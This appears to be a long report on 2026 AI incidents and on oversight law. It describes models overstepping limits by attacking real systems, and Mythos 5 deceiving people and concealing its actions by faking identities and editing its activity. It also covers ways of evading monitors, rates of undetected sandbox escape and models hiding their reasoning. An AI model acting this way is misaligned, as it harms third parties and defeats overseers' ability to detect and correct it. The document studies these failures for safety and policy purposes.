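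| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged with the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system refusing access | Engaged with it in 23% of replays, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Left the target alone in every replay |

Opus 4.7 cared about having permission but was careless about checking, raising the question in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When the investigators asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

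In July, all three models appeared to have made roughly the same mistake of treating real systems as part of the exercise. The replays show that different information would have stopped each of them. They also nearly reversed the ranking of how worrying the models are, and Anthropic now considers Mythos 5 the most worrying of the three. Anyone who had set policy based on the July account of the models' beliefs would have worried about the wrong model.

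Anthropic has drawn a practical lesson that doesn't depend on knowing what a model intended or believed. It now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction applies whatever the model believes, while a false claim leaves the model to work out what is real.

### The British test

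The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month, but nobody had told the models in its tests that they had no internet access. AISI had deliberately given them access to see what they could do under realistic conditions, and had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

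In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so this was a new and worse kind of conduct. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October verdict on it as severe overreach and dishonesty.

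AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The chain of thought gave mixed evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's conclusion that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", although the model apparently still took the developers on the site for characters in the exercise. The set-up was partly to blame, because a faulty prompt in some runs had led the model to think that the task had no solution within its limits, but the model also misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

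In October, AISI's researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In very long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model resume its task in a simulated environment or asked it a direct question.

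With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 trials when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, did not attack. Tang and colleagues had found a similar gap between judging and acting in models from 2024 and 2025, so it has persisted in much more capable models. However, "continuing" included preparing an attack as well as carrying one out, and the size of the gap depended on the question. The gap was clear in only three of the models when the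 researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model read before acting, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary of past work. The scope reminders lost most of their effect over a much shorter distance. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two teams also studied different incidents.

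Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and collected 15 types they considered plainly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now keep such files. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

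The researchers call this motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument favoured carrying on. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real. A model arguing for the truth therefore had good arguments available, and the bad arguments were bound to be on the other side. The comparison with less capable models is more persuasive. "Motivated" also needn't imply a hidden wish. The researchers suspect that training rewards a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, true or not, though they had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this.

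While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure and another version without them. It released the second, which its staff found more usable, but now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Developers can therefore measure and reduce the bias without first deciding what the model believes.

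### Does it count if the model thinks it is a simulation?

Safety testers can't let models attack real people, so they have to use simulations. Suppose a model in such a test writes that its surroundings are fake and then does something terrible. The statement is true, and the model has harmed nobody. A developer might fairly ask why the result should count against the model.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. But in 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have behaved better in a situation it took to be real.

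The opposite distortion affects the models that did well. The newest Claude models rarely or never delivered an attack, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or merely better at spotting a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the setting as simulated. Their main reason is the July incidents, in several of which models' outputs described real systems this way. They also cite OpenAI, which detected such statements in 0.76 per cent of the traffic from its internal use of a model, where the work is real.

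The advice is sound as long as nobody reads the results as a forecast of how often a model would do harm in ordinary work. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In AISI's exercises, Claude Opus 5 delivered an attack in 1 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. The tests count different things, and in Anthropic's, an automated auditor was trying to provoke the model. The comparison between models is still useful, because Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both tests.

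A false belief about internet access explains the Hugging Face break-in less well, because OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had found an open connection. Anthropic has also built a simplified simulation of the break-in, and none of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. After Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks where cheating earned a reward, that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Training that rewards success by any means could therefore produce conduct like that of OpenAI's agents. The experiment doesn't show that such training caused their conduct, because they were another company's models in a much harder situation.

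### Monitors that read the reasoning

Companies would rather stop an agent than investigate it afterwards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them. This reasoning helps the monitor only if it reflects what the agent is doing.

With Mythos 5, the chain of thought made the monitor less effective. Anthropic checked the run with the malicious package using an existing monitor that reviews records after the fact, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. The monitor, like the model, treated the run as simulated because the model had repeatedly stated that it was. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. With the research model, by contrast,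 the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A developer therefore can't simply ignore the reasoning, but it might run one monitor with the reasoning and another without. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in its tests.

Monitoring may get harder. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

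One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives AISI's figures. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do it without being told.

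In a third test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Another recent model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, managed 32 per cent.

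These trends affect investigations as well as alarms. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it less open to scrutiny, because accountability depends on scrutiny. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full chain of thought for every model they studied, and say they could not have analysed the July incident without it. Resampling needs only a model's actions, so it would still work on a model that wrote down no reasoning. But the investigators chose which evidence to alter after reading what Mythos 5 had written about simulated internets and planted characters. Without that text, they would have had to guess which evidence to alter.

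## Should systems that lack judgement be kept out of some decisions?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held simple typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists proposed using such programs with real patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, and his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is still the classic argument for keeping computers out of some decisions.

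The book accepts delegating some tasks to machines. Weizenbaum thought that flying a plane on a set course was a proper job for a machine and that interviewing psychiatric patients was not, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). His objection did not depend on computers doing the job badly. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum's work, quotes a passage granting that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes get them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

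### Bad decisions and wrongful ones

Most people who want to keep machines out of serious decisions have a more ordinary worry, which is that the machine will decide badly. Their argument, which I will call the performance argument, is at its best when it makes no general claims about symbols and reality:

1. Some decisions turn on unusual facts that nobody listed in advance.
2. A system can do well in ordinary cases and still fail in an unusual one, because it mispredicts what will happen, does not recognise what is real, or gives the harm no weight.
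3. In some decisions, such a failure is grave and hard to undo.
4. A competent person with enough time and information fails less often.
5. So people should make these decisions until a system's record shows that it does at least as well.

This version can lose to evidence, and the restriction it supports ends when the record is good enough. Weizenbaum's objection is different, and has no such end point. It is a dignity argument:

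1. A person on whom somebody passes judgement has a claim to more than a correct result. They can expect consideration from someone who grasps what the decision will mean for them.
2. A system without understanding cannot give them this.
3. So its judgement wrongs them even when it is correct.

If a sentencing program always chose the sentence the wisest judge would have chosen, the performance argument would give no reason to keep it out of court, but the dignity argument would.

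One reply is that the dignity argument is often really an argument about performance. Weizenbaum argued that people know some things only because they have human bodies, or because other people have treated them as human beings. If a therapist who has never grieved helps grieving patients less, the therapy is worse, and a clinical trial could measure the difference. This reply addresses many of Weizenbaum's examples, but not the perfect sentencing program.

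The dignity argument also needs narrowing, because it seems to apply only where a decision assesses somebody's character or worth, or deliberately harms them. Some cities allocate school places by lottery, which involves no understanding of the children, yet few parents think a fair lottery insults them. A speed camera has no understanding either, and neither system is meant to assess character or worth. Even where the argument applies, a person might reasonably care more about accuracy than about being considered by a human. If people can waive their claim to a human decision, the argument supports a right to ask for one more than a ban on automated decisions.

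In a 1972 article, Weizenbaum made another complaint that seems to me firmer than either argument. He argued that when nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. A law can solve this problem by giving people a right to reasons and an appeal. Understanding would not solve it, since an official who understood everything but refused to give reasons would be just as hard to challenge.

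### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly against missiles, radars and warships, and generally where there are no civilians and a human supervisor can step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require effective human supervision.

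The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) focuses more on the commander than on the machine. The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. But an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so the commander doesn't know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The commander must therefore judge every possible strike before switching the weapon on. That may be feasible when the target is a warship, which will still be a lawful target in an hour, but a soldier can surrender a second before the strike, which makes attacking him unlawful.

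A landmine also fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but people do not object to landmines for lacking understanding. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender would ease the practical problem, but the ICRC also holds that commanders cannot delegate the legal judgement to a machine process, however good.

The ICRC considers machine learning an added danger, because using a weapon whose output nobody can predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". Someone who judges weapons by results could object that an opaque system can still hit the right target 999 times in 1,000, while an old howitzer that its gunners understand perfectly often misses. The ICRC answers that enemies hack, deceive and jam such systems, so a rate measured in trials may not hold in battle. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, though it applies to some degree to any weapon with sensors.

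Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, makes both the performance and the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, in policing as well as war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and the report argues that a machine could not read subtle human cues, weigh proportionality or talk somebody down. Part of this already looks dated because language models hold fluent conversations, although nobody has shown that one could calm an armed man. The report says the dignity argument would hold even if the weapons made no errors, because they cannot value a life or feel compassion, and they reduce people to data points.

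Ordinary artillery is the hardest case for this argument. A crew that fires at map coordinates knows nothing about the individuals it kills, and a shell cannot feel compassion. Human Rights Watch could answer that somebody in the crew chose to fire and has to live with that choice, but somebody also chooses to activate an autonomous weapon. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill people without considering them as individuals, much of modern warfare is wrong for the same reason. The argument is more persuasive against a weapon that selects particular people by their characteristics, since it seems to pass a kind of judgement on them. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* likewise finds the ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target humans directly.

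The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for judging these weapons by results. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is clearly identified, and that it doesn't take revenge. He points to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a weapon should be judged morally by how well it performs, whoever or whatever controls it, and that a ban could forbid a machine that would have spared civilians.

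The survey is a good reason to compare real machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. However, it does not measure how well the machines would do, and there is no public record of autonomous weapons' mistakes to compare with a record of soldiers' mistakes. Until there is, the performance argument favours restriction, because its default is that people decide.

Some proposals avoid the question of what machines lack. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists behaviours that AI systems must never engage in, such as breaking into computers or physically attacking humans. But it allows a possible exception for authorised military uses that comply with the laws of war, so it does not settle the dispute about weapons.

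Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 its review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

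The Swiss chair called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted it. A week earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC and Russia disagree less about the law than this suggests. The ICRC also thinks that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and already prohibits some of them. It wants a treaty to specify which ones before hard-to-reverse practices take hold.

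### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applicants and scoring borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anybody acts on it. Otherwise, Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve each decision.

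The article's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. This matches the performance argument, and nothing in the article refers to a lack of understanding in machines. The Act's preamble is closer to Weizenbaum's view. It allows AI to support judges but states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", with no exception for a system that decides cases well. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duty by itself.

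Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result, and demand that a human step in.

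The right in Article 22 applies even when the decision is right, which seems to fit the dignity argument. But it covers a spreadsheet formula as much as a neural network, so it doesn't rest on anything specific to AI. Article 22 also lets a statute authorise such decisions, which would be odd if a decision made without understanding always wronged the person. It fits Weizenbaum's complaint about unanswerable machines better than either argument. It also reflects a worry about people. When the European Commission explained an earlier version of the rule in 1992, it feared that officials would give too much weight to a result that looked objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility.

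In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score and a bank formally made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee sign off on the result.

Only some of these duties apply now. Article 22 has applied since May 2018. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, while still permitting software that helps a person assess evidence of actual involvement. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028, according to Medsker and Virmani (2026), in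 *The accountability vacuum*. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. (The EU Code of Practice concerns the makers of large general-purpose models, who have separate duties.)

### Driverless cars

Driving is a better test of the performance argument than weapons are, because there are records of how both people and machines drive. The dignity argument hardly applies to driving, because a car that gives way at a junction isn't judging anybody.

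Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Even if these cars lack human understanding, they are not more dangerous than people on average. Keeping them off the road until they understand driving as people do would mean accepting injury crashes that they would have avoided.

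The figure is less informative about fatal accidents. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, which would mean roughly three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. An average is also weak evidence about rare situations, and the performance argument is mostly about those.

One such situation arose that autumn, when several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

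A person who sees police cars blocking the lanes will usually guess that there is a danger ahead, such as workers on the road, even if no lesson covered it. So the closure supports the second premise of the performance argument, that a system can do well in ordinary cases and fail in an unusual one. It also shows a weakness that the crash average can hide, which is that cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers usually make mistakes one at a time. But a handful of cars at one closure doesn't establish a failure rate, and it doesn't cancel the 82 per cent. A city could have fewer crashes in a year and still face a small chance of many cars failing at once.

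California's response was narrower than the general argument for restriction suggests. It barred the cars only from the kind of road where they had failed, and they were still running on city streets a week later. Regulators did not have to decide whether a Waymo understands what a police car is for. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and targets work similarly, by confining a machine to conditions in which people can anticipate what it will do.

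### When the overseer only approves

Both arguments for restriction usually lead to a compromise in which the machine proposes a decision and a person makes it. The common objection is that the person tends to approve whatever the machine proposes, so the safeguard provides little real protection.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, suggests that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even trained people. The researchers studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning,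 compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

The harm on the flawed cases was probably larger than the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six cases, because both groups received sound suggestions on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Still, the doctors didn't simply accept every suggestion, or they would presumably have done much worse. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether a doctor with a fallible assistant does better or worse than a doctor alone.

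An overseer can also make things worse by overruling a machine that was right. Suppose that a system makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, that the overseer catches a share *c* of these errors, and that she wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after her review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If a reviewer catches 40 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions, the effect of her review depends on how accurate the system is.

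| Wrong decisions by the system alone | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The same overseer greatly reduces the errors of a poor system, barely changes those of a fairly good one, and more than doubles those of a very good one. These numbers are invented, and all errors are counted equally. A reviewer who caught only the catastrophic errors could be worth having in every row. But the example shows why someone who supports human review only because it improves decisions should expect to give it up in some fields as systems improve.

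According to the dignity argument, an overseer who approves everything is worse than no overseer, because the person whose loan or parole is at stake gets a human signature without any human consideration and may believe that somebody weighed their case. On this view, the overseer has to give each case time and attention, which an official with 30 seconds for each file can't do.

Agents can also act faster than human overseers can intercept them, a problem that Medsker and Virmani note and that Wiener worried about in 1960. A person cannot review every action of an agent that issues thousands of commands an hour, but may still be able to approve the few that cannot be undone.

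An organisation can test its overseers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The same test on a loan officer or a doctor would measure *c*, and a second test with correct proposals would measure *w*. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they give in to it.

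## How do safety laws and risk assessments treat intent and understanding?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines danger partly in terms of crimes. Several of the crimes it names require a particular state of mind, but the law does not specify whether an AI model can meet that requirement. Most other safety rules do not depend on machine intent, because they concern what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

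SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". In the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

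- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- act, again without such oversight, in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human"
- evade the control of its developer or user

### Crimes that need a state of mind

The comparison with a human is harder than it looks, because the same movements can be theft or not depending on what the person intends and believes. Someone who walks off with another person's umbrella is a thief if they mean to keep it, but not if they think it is theirs.

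SB 53 doesn't specify the state of mind of the hypothetical human who takes the agent's actions. If this person has no state of mind, nothing an agent does could amount to theft or murder, and the clause would have no effect, a result courts try to avoid when they interpret laws. If the person has the agent's own state of mind, someone has to determine what it was. The most workable reading is probably to ask what a jury would infer about a person who did the same things with the same information.

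Suppose a bank instructs the agent managing its cash to end every day above a required minimum balance. One evening the bank is short, and the agent moves $1.2 billion out of a client's account to make up the difference. The bank collapses overnight, and the client never gets the money back. The loss is large enough to meet SB 53's threshold, and there was no meaningful oversight because nobody reviewed the transfer.

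*CALCRIM No. 1800. Theft by Larceny (Pen. Code, § 484)* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, lists four elements that prosecutors must prove to convict a person of ordinary theft. The elements are that the defendant took someone else's property, did so without the owner's consent, moved the property and kept it for at least a moment, and intended to deprive the owner of it permanently or for long enough to destroy most of its value to them. The bank's records could prove every element except intent.

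| The agent's state of mind | Would it be theft if a human did it? |
|---|---|
| It plans never to return the money | Yes |
| It plans to return the money in the morning | Probably not larceny, but perhaps embezzlement, a form of theft by someone the owner trusted, which can be temporary |
| It has misread a label and treats the money as the bank's own | No, because a sincere belief in a right to the property is a defence, even if the belief is unreasonable |
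| It never considers whose money it is | Probably not, because careless taking is not larceny |

The client loses the same amount in every row. The misread label is the most awkward case for a safety law. The Judicial Council cites the case of a landlady who took a tenant's belongings to cover cleaning fees. A court reversed her conviction in 1920 because she really believed she was entitled to them. The same defence might apply to a model that reasons its way into a convenient belief, as Mythos 5 did when it concluded that its internet was simulated.

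A plan to give property back does not always excuse taking it. In *People v. Davis*, a Supreme Court of California case, a man took a shirt from a department store's stock to "return" it for a refund. The court held that this counted as an intent to deprive the store permanently, even though the store would end up with the shirt. It could infer this intent from his actions, without a confession.

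The rest of the definition depends less on the agent's state of mind. The agent did not help with a weapon. If it used a stolen password to reach the client's account, most people would call that a cyberattack, though SB 53 does not define the word. If it split the transfer into sums too small to set off the bank's alarms, it arguably evaded the bank's control. But if it had ordinary permission to move client money and made one large transfer, whether the definition applies depends on the comparison with a human thief.

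SB 53 does not impose prison sentences, which limits the practical importance of this puzzle. A developer assessing risks in advance has to judge whether its model might take money on this scale, but it can do so without deciding what a future agent will be thinking. The difficulty is greater after an incident, because the developer has 15 days to report one that qualifies and must explain why it does. Anthropic, by comparison, took about six weeks to withdraw its first account of what its own models had believed. A cautious company could simply report every large loss.

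O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this kind of comparison the "Fictive Approach". Under this approach, saying that an AI system broke the law means that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The approach requires no new legal category for machines. Lawyers already reason in a similar way about a king who is immune from prosecution. They can call his act unlawful by working out what would follow if he had no immunity.

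O'Keefe expects the comparison to fit less well as agents grow less like people. Suppose 300 copies of the bank's agent each move $4 million, and none of them knows about the others' transfers. No human could do that, and it is unclear whether to imagine the thief as one person who knows the whole plan or as 300 people who know of no plan. O'Keefe would rather place legal duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights.

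Those duties would still need some treatment of mental states. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests that courts could infer them from evidence, as they do with people and companies. A court might treat an agent as knowing anything that was in its input, and also consider its instructions, training and chain of thought. The input rule would be simple to apply, but it is a crude guide to what influences an agent. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence in its input that the internet was real, but its behaviour depended on how plainly and how recently it had read this. The rule may be acceptable anyway, since courts also treat a company as knowing what is in its own files.

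The article also suggests dropping the mental element. An agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" (the asterisk distinguishes it from the human crime) if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. A similar "theft*" would cover the bank's agent in most rows of the table, regardless of what it planned to do in the morning. Only the case of the misread label would remain difficult, but an investigator could examine the label.

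### New York named the mental states, then removed them

New York's legislature was more explicit at first. In June 2025 it passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which covered deaths or serious injuries of 100 or more people and damage of at least $1 billion. This included harm caused by a model acting without meaningful human intervention, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

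Grammatically, the bill used these mental states to describe the crimes, and it did not clearly require the model to have one. It excluded offences that a person can commit without a guilty state of mind, but did not say what mental state to assume when imagining that a human had done what the model did. The list also fit New York's criminal code poorly, because the code's four mental states are intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. A lawyer would have had to work out whether the list covered crimes that require knowledge, and whether "gross" negligence meant criminal negligence.

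The same bill contained a much simpler test. It required developers to report a model that was "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An engineer can compare the model's behavior with the user's instructions without judging intent. But the test is broad, because agents constantly take small steps that nobody requested, and the increased-risk condition would have had to exclude nearly all of them.

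The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the New York bill as narrower than California's law because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the bill's text, that condition applied only where another human had inflicted the harm, so it would not have protected the developer of an agent that acted alone.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She objected to the bill as a whole, not to the mental states in particular. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

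That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 text and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its four crimes. It omits the words "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", but the problem remains because murder and theft still require a state of mind. New York may be able to resolve this more easily than California because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act.

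A smaller change makes the law better suited to systems that develop their own aims. The 2025 text defined AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", which fits poorly with aims that arise in training without anyone specifying them. The final text, like California's, covers models with "explicit or implicit objectives", so legislators can evidently attribute objectives to a machine without deciding whether it has a mind.

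### When deception has to be reported

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numerical settings that make up the model), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that late changes limited some categories to events that result in harm.

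Only the remaining kind relies on deception. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one needs to have been hurt, but the conduct must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. California therefore uses deception as an early warning of harm, which is sensible because a model that misleads its developers may also defeat the safeguards that would have revealed other problems.

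California's law doesn't define "deceptive". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), part of the EU's rules for large general-purpose models, defines deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". An investigator would have to show a pattern of false beliefs, but not that the model wished to mislead anyone. The definition may be too broad, since a model that regularly invents sources would also meet it. California's law avoids this problem by requiring that the deception subvert controls or monitoring.

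The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents. Nobody was reported injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the company found no attempt at concealment. In the British test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but it did so after someone outside the company challenged it, and the clause covers only deception of the developer. New York copied the definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

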